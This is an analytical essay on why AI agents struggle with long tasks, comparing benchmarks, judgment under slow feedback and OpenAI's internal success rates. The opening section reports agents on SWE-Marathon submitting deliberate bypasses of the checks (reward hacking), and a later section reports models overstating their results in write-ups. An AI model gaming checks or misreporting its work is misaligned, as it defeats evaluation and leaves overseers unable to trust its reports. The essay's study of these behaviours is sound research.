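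On SWE-Marathon, agents tried something that looked like reward hacking in 13.8% of the 1,300 attempts. In 10.2% (132 attempts), the submitted work contained a deliberate way around the checks. The benchmark's defenses caught all 132, so none succeeded. However, the audit can find only hacks that leave traces, so it might miss an agent that quietly shaped its code to fit the visible tests.

It isn't clear that length itself makes agents cheat. Desai and colleagues cite another benchmark, SpecBench, where the gap between agents' scores on visible and hidden tests widens as the amount of code grows. More cheating on bigger projects could explain this, but so could more honest mistakes that the visible tests don't cover. SWE-Marathon also has no short tasks for comparison.

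Bypass rates differed greatly between models. Over 200 attempts each, GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0% and Opus 4.7 in 0.5% (one attempt). All three had the same tasks and time limits. If longer tasks push agents toward cheating, some models are hardly affected, at least in this setting.

An agent that submits a bypass scores zero, so the success rates may understate how many tasks it could have solved honestly if it had kept trying. For GPT-5.5 with Terminus 2, a basic open-source scaffold, reward hacking accounted for 24 of 42 classified failures. We can't tell from those failures whether the model lacked the insight for the task or couldn't sustain the work.

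### What extra running time adds

For a while, agents gained much less than people did from extra time on a hard project. The clearest evidence came from METR's RE-Bench in 2024, which gave agents and human experts the same machine learning research problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours divided among several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent did. The agents found good solutions quickly and then gained little, while the experts continued to improve. At the time, this strongly supported the idea that sustaining work is a separate ability from solving hard problems.

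Newer agents keep improving for much longer. FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very demanding software and research tasks from Proximal Labs, allows runs of many hours. Its creators say in a post reproduced in Backlist's *Claude Fable 5 ranks #1 on FrontierSWE* that Claude Fable 5 works productively for close to 20 hours on many of the tasks. They call the model's results the biggest jump in capability since they released the benchmark.

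Agents also seemed to be limited by their token budgets in early work on MirrorCode. According to a summary quoted in *Links for 2026-04-12* (axisofordinary, 2026), agents working on the harder programs were still making progress when they ran out of tokens. With a larger budget, the summary said, Opus 4.6 would plausibly have rebuilt Pkl, a programming language and the hardest target discussed. Epoch AI later let one run on a large program continue for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. The length of that run doesn't show that the agent kept making progress throughout, and the most complex programs remained unsolved at launch.

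The essay *My picture of the present in AI* says that AI can often complete tasks that would take the best human experts many months, if the work is easy to verify with few resources and the AI has a somewhat customized scaffold and a great deal of computing power. The agents make big errors along the way and are sometimes badly mistaken about what is going on, but they succeed because they can keep making progress and checking whether they've finished. If this is right, long running times help mainly because the verifier stops errors from accumulating, and they should help much less without one.

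SWE-Marathon seems to show that longer attempts succeed less often. Desai and colleagues ranked the attempts at each task by the number of tokens used. The fifth of attempts that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the fifth that used the most. On a task to translate a robot-control model from one machine learning framework to another, successful attempts used a median of 2.2 million tokens and failed ones 9.0 million. None of the 71 attempts in which Terminus 2 had to compact the agent's history passed, compared with 8.9% of the rest.

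An agent that succeeds quickly stops, while one that is struggling continues until it gives up or runs out of time. Long attempts would therefore fail more often even if every extra hour helped. The ranking also mixes scaffolds that use very different numbers of tokens. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per attempt with Terminus 2 and 4.8 million with OpenAI's Codex. To measure how much extra time helps, researchers have to give the same agent the same task with different time limits, as METR did in RE-Bench.

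A better model can improve results more than a longer run. On ProgramBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made about five times as many calls as Opus 4.7 and cost seven times as much per program, but came close to a full solution about half as often.

On some tasks, the point at which agents stop gaining from extra time has moved from a few hours in 2024 to most of a day in 2026. This makes a fixed barrier to long work less likely. It doesn't show that agents now gain as much from extra time as people do, because neither FrontierSWE's 20-hour figure nor the MirrorCode runs include results for human experts given the same amount of time.

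### Did agents reach a junior engineer's day?

Douglas forecast that by the middle of 2026 agents would do close to a junior engineer's day of work, or a couple of hours of competent, independent work. For well-specified tasks with good tests, he was right and perhaps too cautious. METR's central estimate of the 50% time horizon, though very uncertain, had already passed a working day with Claude Opus 4.6. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the 80% time horizon at slightly under two hours, very close to the couple of hours in his forecast. Agents also did well on the separate stages of SWE-Milestone, most of which would take a developer at least a day. The low scores on SWE-Marathon don't contradict his forecast, because even its shortest task would take an expert a full working week.

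He was less clearly right about independence. A junior engineer who can't finish a job by the end of the day will usually say so, but agents often submit broken work without noticing. They did this in nearly all the classified failures on SWE-Marathon, and also in Multi-step SWE. By the middle of 2026, an agent could often produce a day's worth of code, but someone else still had to check whether it worked.

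## Judgement and slow feedback in long tasks

An agent that submits broken work without noticing has misjudged how well it is doing. How easily an agent can judge its own work depends partly on *feedback*, which is anything that shows it the results of its choices. Feedback is fast if it arrives before the agent has built much on a choice, and clear if it shows whether the choice was right.

If a programmer breaks the function that calculates sales tax in an online shop, a test fails within seconds and identifies the function. But suppose that in her first week she designs the shop's database with room for only one address per customer. Everything works until eight months later, when the shop starts selling gifts, which go to a different address from the bill. By then the checkout, the invoices and the returns system all rely on each customer having one address. The better design would have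 been no harder to write, but she had no sign of the mistake while it was easy to correct.

The speed of feedback and its clarity can vary independently. A training run that takes a week and ends in a single score gives slow but clear feedback. Customers may say on the first day that an app feels odd, which is fast feedback but unclear.

*Judgment* is the ability to estimate how well the work is going when no check can confirm it. An engineer with good judgment might have asked about gifts in the first week. It helps to distinguish poor feedback from difficulty, because researchers can remove feedback without changing the work. If they hide the test suite, for example, the agent still has to write the same program. Peng and colleagues, however, would count poor feedback as part of a task's difficulty.

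Feedback tends to get worse as tasks get longer. An agent on a ten-minute task sees most consequences of a decision within ten minutes, but an early decision in a ten-week project can go wrong in the ninth week, and there are few chances to learn from outcomes that take so long to appear. Some failures that seem to come from a task's length may therefore come from weak judgment, as Douglas's remark about feedback loops suggested.

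### Messier tasks of the same length

Kwa and colleagues noticed in 2025 that agents struggled in "messy" conditions, so they listed 16 ways real work is messier than benchmark tasks. Two contractors and a researcher then labelled METR's HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, giving each task one point for every factor it had. Several factors concern feedback. A task gets a point if the worker has no ready way to check an answer midway, and another if the instructions leave real doubt about how METR will score the result. Other factors, such as limited supplies or real-time coordination with other agents, have little to do with feedback.

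The average task had 3.2 messiness points, and none had more than 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On the HCAST tasks, each extra point went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain. In the earlier example of an agent with a 16-hour horizon, doubling the human time from 16 hours to 32 lowered its success rate by 14 percentage points. Very roughly, two extra messiness points went with the same drop in success as doubling the task's length.

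Messier tasks also tended to be longer, so messiness may explain part of the fall in success on METR's long tasks. It is hard to say how much. Kwa and colleagues chose factors they already expected to be difficult for the models of the time, which probably exaggerates the relationship between messiness and failure, and the total messiness score doesn't separate feedback from the other 12 or so factors. Success on tasks of under an hour still rose by 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and tidier halves.

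Transcripts show that agents often couldn't tell whether their answer was right in two of the hardest tasks for their length, which involved working out a hidden function with a penalty for every probe. Agents also seldom looked for information before they needed it. In one task, the instructions mentioned a file that explained how to use a programming interface, but agents typically guessed the commands and opened the file only after getting an error.

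Making a task messier for people may not make it harder for a model. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of papers, gave the files meaningless names, and removed the hint about which paper to look in. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. With the original wording, o1 often searched for the phrase "AR report", found nothing because the file name used "ARA", and guessed. Without the hint, it searched more widely.

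### When people judge the whole result

Tests give fast feedback, but they cover only part of what makes a change to a program good. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026) measured how much they miss. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, who decide what those projects accept, reviewed 296 changes that AI models had written for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The five models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

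The maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' changes that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness. METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

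Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Other changes broke existing code or didn't fix the reported problem, even though they had passed. Human developers usually revise their work after a review, but the agents had only one attempt and no feedback. For this reason METR doesn't claim that the agents lack the ability to satisfy maintainers, and it thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems.

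OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests from real projects can also be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular solution. That doesn't seem to offset the gap here. When METR had the maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, across 27 issues, they found valid work on only one issue.

The human solutions to these tasks changed about 17 lines on average, so length can't explain why half of the passing work was unacceptable. Agents can misjudge short repairs as well as long projects. METR had earlier done a smaller review of one model's work on 18 tasks where the changes averaged over 500 lines. Comparing the two reviews might have shown whether the gap between passing and acceptable work widens on larger changes, but the results aren't strictly comparable because METR's own staff did the earlier review, without a human baseline.

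Repairs to METR's own software provide similar evidence from even easier work. Kwa and colleagues used these repairs to compare maintainers with contractors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 also attempted them, and the maintainers graded the results by hand. The simplest job was to add short comments to ten files, which took a maintainer about five minutes. The models failed at it in all of their roughly 30 attempts. Tests can't measure whether a comment is helpful, but missing feedback may not be the main reason for these failures. A contractor needed 93 minutes for the same job, so unfamiliarity with the code clearly matters as well.

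### METR's judgment tasks

METR tested judgement more directly in its November 2026 update, in which Kinniment and colleagues studied abilities relevant to automating AI research. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

On the first task, Newsroom America, summarizing coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The article doesn't define the bar, but both statements can be true if the bar is lower than usefulness. The designs would then have improved from clearly inadequate to marginal within a year without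 becoming useful.

Evaluation design is an example of work with slow feedback. The designer may learn that an evaluation is flawed only after other people have run models on it and found, say, that an agent can get full marks through a loophole. But a poor design could also come from a lack of ideas, which would make it a matter of difficulty. The philosophy task has a different problem, which is that people often disagree about whether finished work is good. Lee observes this about ordinary workplaces, and people disagree about philosophical arguments more than most things. A model that scores these arguments less well than humans do may be reasoning badly, or it may have different standards from the people whose scores METR used.

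### Choosing experiments better than experts

Choosing experiments also takes judgment, and models have become very good at it under some conditions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The tested model describes an experiment in words. To keep programming skill out of the comparison, a separate agent, always running Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment on a single H100 (an AI chip) and reports the result. The tested model then decides what to try next.

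Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and took the best human attempt on each as the standard. They compared how much computing the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. A model that reaches that score with 20 hours of computing when the expert needed 40 has a *compute multiplier* of 2.

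Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval: 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts. So a model can make good decisions over a run that lasts days, even when nobody tells it what to try.

It does get excellent feedback, though, because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with a reliable score that usually takes less than ten minutes to compute. By their own rating, these problems average 7.5 on METR's messiness scale, more than twice the average for METR's tasks in 2025. A high overall messiness score evidently doesn't stop a model from beating experts. But some of the scale's factors are absent from these problems, including the lack of a clean signal of progress, which they consider among the most important in real research.

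The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. Two runs of the same experiment can give slightly different scores by chance. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring this variation and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

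### Failing to match a new training method

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also from October 2026, reported much less favorable results. Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though they already knew about the human method and still didn't fully solve the problem.

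The two studies set very different standards. TasteVal's standard is what a good researcher can do with one chip and 40 hours of computing. Epoch AI's is a method that people had already found, and we hear about such methods because they worked. Plenty of researchers who try to improve training find nothing comparable, so many experts might also fail Epoch AI's test if they had to make the discovery on demand.

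The Epoch AI test also requires more originality than TasteVal. When Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions in TasteVal, it found none with a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either; most combined known techniques, which was enough to set the standard that Opus 5.5 beat. A model could therefore excel at TasteVal and still be unable to invent a training method.

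So difficulty may explain much of the shortfall in Epoch AI's test. The overstated reports are better evidence of weak judgment. TasteVal wouldn't have exposed that weakness in the same way, because it scores only the submission, not the model's assessment of it. In ordinary research, someone who wrongly believes a method works can spend the next month running the wrong experiments.

### Comparing tasks of the same length

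To test whether weak judgment causes failures on long tasks, researchers need to keep the task the same and change only the feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn came close to this on four of the TasteVal problems, where they gave models the same budgets but hid the scores, the data used to calculate them, and the description of what the score measured.

| Model | Compute multiplier with scores | Compute multiplier without scores |
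|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

Without scores, Opus 5.0 fell from slightly better than the experts to needing nearly twice as much computing as they did. That comparison is unfair to the models because the experts still had their scores, so comparing each model's results with and without scores is more useful. Both models lost at least half of their efficiency without scores, although neither drop is statistically significant with only four problems.

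In almost every run, the models tried to make up for the missing feedback by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it thought the hidden score would measure. Opus 4.5 usually set aside some of its training data for testing, and its tests often predicted the real score poorly. Building a good test takes judgment, and Opus 5.0 seems to have been better at it, but its multiplier still fell by about half.

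Hiding the description both removed feedback and made the goal vaguer, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. A cleaner version would use tasks of different lengths, tell the agent exactly what counts as success, and delay only the results. For example, researchers could give an agent one-day and ten-day software projects and show it the results of the final tests either after every change or only at the end.

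Suppose the agent completed 80% of the short projects and 70% of the long ones with immediate results, but 65% and 15% without them. Most of its failures on long projects without immediate results would then be due to weak judgment, because it could sustain the work when it knew how it was doing. If it completed only 15% of the long projects even with immediate results, the cause would have to be something else, such as history dependence or stages that are too hard. Human engineers should also do the projects under both conditions, since they would probably do worse without tests too.

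The evidence suggests that weak judgement explains some of the failures usually blamed on length, perhaps a large share in software. The gap between Claude Opus 4.7's results on MirrorCode and ProgramBench supports this, as do the poorly checked submissions on SWE-Marathon. Weak judgement can't explain all of these failures, because models also lose track of a running total when every step is obvious. But it can make other problems worse, since an incomplete repair does far more harm if the agent treats it as complete and builds on it for another week.

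## Success rates on real work inside AI companies

OpenAI has published success rates for agents on real work inside an AI company, and they are much lower than benchmark results suggest for tasks of the same length. Benchmark designers choose tasks they can score, while company staff give agents whatever they need done, which may depend on private code, a colleague's half-finished experiment or a decision nobody wrote down.

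### How OpenAI measured success

OpenAI published its figures in two reports with the main title *Research acceleration*. The first, from September 6, 2026, describes how the company measures its agents' work. The second, from November 18, builds on those measurements and adds results up to October.

Members of OpenAI's research organization gave these tasks to coding agents in their ordinary work. The company calls them all researchers, although some build infrastructure or manage projects. For the September report, OpenAI used another AI agent to judge whether each task succeeded, and counted only tasks whose outcome that agent could determine. The success chart also leaves out any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would take, whereas METR times people on many of its tasks.

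Leaving out uncertain outcomes could raise or lower the success rate, because researchers may leave no record of the outcome when they give up on an agent's attempt or when they get a useful answer and move on. The classifier might also accept work that only looks finished. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* reports that apparently completed work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

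The November report estimates how often agents completed tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates fell less with task length than they would if errors compounded. If a six-hour task were two three-hour tasks in a row, an agent that succeeded at each 46% of the time would finish both 21% of the time. But researchers may give the agent a long task only when they expect it to succeed, so the long tasks here may be easier than most tasks of that length.

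In the September report, OpenAI said that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. If that was still true in October, and the 35% counts only unaided successes, the success rate on these tasks would be more than 70% with aided successes included.

This may explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can meet that definition and still need a person to correct it several times during a task.

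### Which kinds of work agents can do

The success rate varies much more with the kind of work than with its length. The table combines OpenAI's three headline results with two other figures from the November report, for answering technical questions and building environments. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives those two figures.

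| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Monitoring looks like an ideal example of long, easy work. Training a large model can take weeks, and somebody has to keep checking that the model is still improving and that no machines have failed. Inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users, is harder because it takes specialized knowledge of chips and memory, and a small mistake can slow the model down or change its answers. Agents do well at monitoring and badly at inference and serving code, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if sustaining work were their main weakness.

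But monitoring a run can last weeks and still have low dependency depth, because each check hardly depends on the one before. An agent could look at the charts every hour and forget everything in between. On a healthy run, the right answer to most checks is that nothing is wrong, so a success rate of 79% would be more impressive if it came mostly from failing runs.

Launching a training run is harder to classify as a difficult task or a long one. It may not take much insight, and an experienced researcher may only have to choose the settings, request some machines and start the job. But the right settings may depend on what a colleague changed last week, and a mistake may not show up until hours after the launch. A very able new employee could fail for the same reasons. I suspect that missing context explains more of these failures than either difficulty or duration, though we can't confirm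 that from a success rate alone.

Success rates on these five kinds of work differ by up to 54 percentage points. In October, success was only 11 points lower on tasks of four to eight hours than on tasks of two to four hours. This comparison isn't controlled. Monitoring tasks may typically take people less time than engineering tasks, so some of the 54-point gap could come from length. The spread is smaller across broader categories. According to TechRadar, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure between August and October.

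OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). In September, the company had noted especially large increases in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work in the table that agents do best.

A change in the mix of delegated tasks could raise the overall success rate even if the agent did not improve. For example, if an agent succeeds at 75% of monitoring and technical questions but only 30% of engineering, its overall success rate rises from about 35% to 46% when the first group grows from 10% to 35% of what researchers delegate. OpenAI's figures are for tasks of similar length, so this would explain the rise only if the mix had shifted that much within each length band.

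Researchers' choice of tasks could also hide progress. Agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, up from 0.5 in May, and more than a tenth of researchers had at least 16 agents running at once. Someone with 16 agents can risk giving a few of them jobs that will probably fail. If researchers assign harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

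### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Three days after the November report, the writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data to criticize forecasts based on METR's chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time on benchmarks and on real work inside AI companies.

Naam bases his benchmark figure on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. He converts a model's score into an 80% time horizon, which comes to 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1, 2026. He estimates that this is 133 times the horizon for real work inside OpenAI and 177 times the horizon inside Google, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

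Naam gets smaller ratios, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, when he matches each company's data with the index score of the corresponding model. The original *AI 2027* scenario, an influential forecast of very rapid AI progress, gives ratios of 111 and 114. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than these forecasts predict. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania has since cited Naam's argument against people who expect very powerful AI soon because of such trends.

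The Google figure comes from the company's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, which consists of a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report (thezvi, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), assesses how far AI has automated the company's own AI research. It finds no significant acceleration of the whole process, though agents are automating some parts with people still involved.

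A horizon of 9 minutes seems low given the same model's other results. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that it scored 77.9% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, and that its agents are helping Google translate projects of more than 800,000 lines from C and C++ into Rust. But agents translating a program can check their version against the working original, and the job may divide into many small pieces. Agents can also help with a huge project without being able to do 80% of its pieces unaided.

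### Checking Naam's numbers

Naam's estimate of OpenAI's internal horizon is plausible. If we treat the two bands in the November report as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (their geometric midpoints) and fit METR's formula to the October success rates, we get a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, which is not far from Naam's 12.

The 80% horizon is sensitive to small changes in the data, however, because it is extrapolated from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. If the success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would have changed by less than ten minutes.

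The choice of 80% matters even more for growth. The same fit to the March figures gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes, so that horizon barely rose in seven months. Over the same period, the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2 hours and 13 minutes. It doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's latest estimate of every 3.6 months. Naam is right that progress on OpenAI's real work looks almost nonexistent at 80% success, but that is weak evidence that agents in general are improving much more slowly than METR's chart suggests.

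The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is uncertain too. The 80% horizon of 26.7 hours was converted from index scores rather than measured. If the 50% horizon is five times as long, as is typical on METR's tasks, it would be more than 130 hours. Few of the tasks in the suite that METR (2026) released in January take people eight hours or more, so the conversion is valid only if the relationship between index scores and hours holds for tasks far longer than those used to establish it. In an addendum, Naam records the objection that the index might not be the ideal measure.

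His matched comparison is fairer and relies less on this assumption. It implies a benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours, which is a quarter of the headline figure but still 33 times the internal horizon of 12 minutes.

It also weakens another objection in the addendum, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. If Anthropic's models set the frontier score, comparing that score with other companies' work would exaggerate the gap, but matching the models avoids this. Anthropic's own staff might still get better results. In November, METR published a months-long investigation of the company. METR found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Some of the key findings were redacted, which Naam calls irresponsible. The rate of progress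 also doesn't measure how often agents complete the tasks that staff give them.

A more serious objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to make an idea work when the idea is wrong, or to find the bug behind a disappointing result when there is no bug. No agent could succeed at these tasks, however short they are, and enough of them would make 80% success unreachable at any task length. The table shows how the 80% horizon changes if we assume a fixed share of OpenAI's tasks is impossible, remove those tasks, and fit METR's formula to the rest.

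| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 77 minutes |

If 20% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon more than doubled between March and October. If 30% are impossible, it tripled. Naam's claim about slow growth therefore depends on few tasks being impossible. The share is unlikely to be as high as 30% for every kind of work, because agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks. His claim about the gap holds up better, since even 77 minutes is only a fifth of 6.6 hours.

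### Duration, difficulty or missing context

Duration doesn't seem to explain the gap. If agents had particular trouble sustaining real work, we'd expect the shortfall to grow with task length, and there's no clear sign that it does. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes means that agents fail at a fifth of tasks that would take a person 12 minutes. A model with an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours and a typical METR curve should fail at only about 1% of them. For tasks of two to four hours, the same curve predicts 89% success, but OpenAI found 46%, so the odds of failure were about ten times as high as predicted. For tasks of four to eight hours, they were about eight and a half times as high. The exact ratios depend on the steepness of the curve.

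Missing context could explain much of the gap. As Lee points out, real tasks, unlike METR's, are often connected to other tasks, and their goals may change while people work on them. METR also measures how long a task takes a newcomer, while OpenAI's estimates might reflect how long it takes someone who already knows the company's systems. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to make the repairs to METR's own software. If the same ratio applies at OpenAI, a task that takes one of its researchers 12 minutes would count as one to three and a half hours on METR's scale, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to a factor of about two to seven. A modest share of impossible tasks could account for much of the rest.

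This is only a possible explanation, because there were few repairs and we don't know whose time OpenAI's estimates reflect. Difficulty probably contributes as well. The poor results on inference code could come from demanding engineering as easily as from unfamiliar systems, and we can't tell which from the success rate alone.

The workplace figures also measure only part of an agent's usefulness. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers at OpenAI said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. An agent that fails half the time can still be useful if a researcher can easily spot the failures and start again. But the figures leave out most of the work of deciding what to do. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote in August, and researchers credited people with all the central ideas they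 named for GPT-6 Astra.

METR's horizon is therefore closer to a measure of what an agent can do when given a clear task and everything needed to complete it, while OpenAI's rates measure how often that ability is enough for work inside a particular company. OpenAI could find out how much of the difference comes from context by giving a sample of its delegated tasks to skilled contractors who have never seen its code. If the contractors also failed at half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, or needed several days for them, the agents' results would look much less like a weakness specific to AI.

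## Whether strengths on hard tasks and on long tasks come apart

An agent might fail at long tasks because it can't sustain work, or because its general ability is too low for anything that demanding. Its success rate alone isn't enough to determine which. Comparing models is more informative, because if hard tasks and long tasks depend on the same ability, a model that is better at hard tasks should also be better at long ones.

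### What separate axes would look like

Difficulty and duration are statistically separate axes if something beyond a model's results on hard, short tasks would help predict its results on long ones. Evidence for this could be two models that perform equally well on one kind of task but clearly differ on the other, or a training method that improves performance on one kind without changing performance on the other.

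Two abilities can be separate and still improve together. A child's height and vocabulary both grow with age, though growing taller doesn't teach a child words. For AI models, the shared cause is investment, since newer models usually get more computing power and more training on all the skills customers want.

Unrelated abilities can be highly correlated across models if both improve over time. Suppose two abilities each rise by 10 points a year, and each model deviates from the trend by about 2 points, independently on each ability. The correlation is about 0.95 among models released evenly over three years, about 0.34 among models from the same six months, and zero among models released on the same day.

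Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and when developers raise it, everything improves. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on each separately because customers want them all.

### The case for a single ability

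In METR's 2025 data, Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time a task takes humans explained 83% of the variation between tasks in the models' average success rate. Models also tended to succeed at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between one model's results and another's. If some models specialized in sustained work and others in insight, we'd expect this correlation to be lower.

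The Epoch Capabilities Index does something similar for whole benchmarks. It gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a steepness α, and predicts the model's score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 0.1, a model 10 points above that level should score 73%, and a model 20 points above it should score 88%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores, so two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through models tested on both. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

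The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For simplicity, the method assumes a single capability. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, this single capability explained an average of 81% of the variation.

A model's overall capability also predicts its time horizon. Ho and colleagues related capability to the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models METR had measured, then tested the relationship on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, did even better, with an R² of 0.97. The FrontierMath result seems to count against the view that hard problems and long tasks need different abilities, although it rests on only about ten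 models. Oddly, scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, predicted the horizons worse than guessing the average would have.

The relationship held reasonably well into 2026. When Epoch AI launched the index, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI lists a record score of 156.2 in February 2026, 6.2 points above GPT-5. GPT-5's horizon was about three hours, so the difference implies a horizon of roughly seven hours for the top-scoring model. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was 12 hours, but the wide interval around that estimate includes seven.

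Newer models have kept improving on both hard and long tasks. GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics benchmarks in September. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it also scored about 90 rating points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase, a test of multi-week office projects with thousands of files. On the usual Elo scale, Astra would win about 63% of direct comparisons with Sol.

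A single ability would also explain why thinking before answering helps with long runs of easy steps as well as with hard problems.

The spread of models' release dates weakens all this evidence. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 across its benchmarks, nearly as high between categories of benchmark (0.68) as within them (0.79). But it warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, and METR's measurements run from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5. The index also includes long projects such as MirrorCode among its 59 benchmarks, so we can't use it as a measure of short, hard problems to compare with a measure of long ones.

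### What general capability leaves out

Epoch AI used principal component analysis to see how models differ apart from general capability. The technique finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation.

The first component explained about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model that scored high on it was good at nearly everything. The second component was much smaller, and only just larger than random data of the same shape would produce. It gave positive weight to office work, using a computer and running a factory in a video game, and negative weight to understanding video, a visual physics test and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five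 lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 last.

This component separates acting from seeing and calculating more clearly than it separates long tasks from short ones. It resembles the division Douglas described, with agents' work at one end and hard mathematics at the other, but the tasks at the agents' end aren't especially long. OSWorld, one of the computer-use tests there, consists mostly of tasks that take a person a few minutes. The other end is at least as much about vision as about difficulty. The component is also fragile, because many models lacked scores on many of the tests, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar models.

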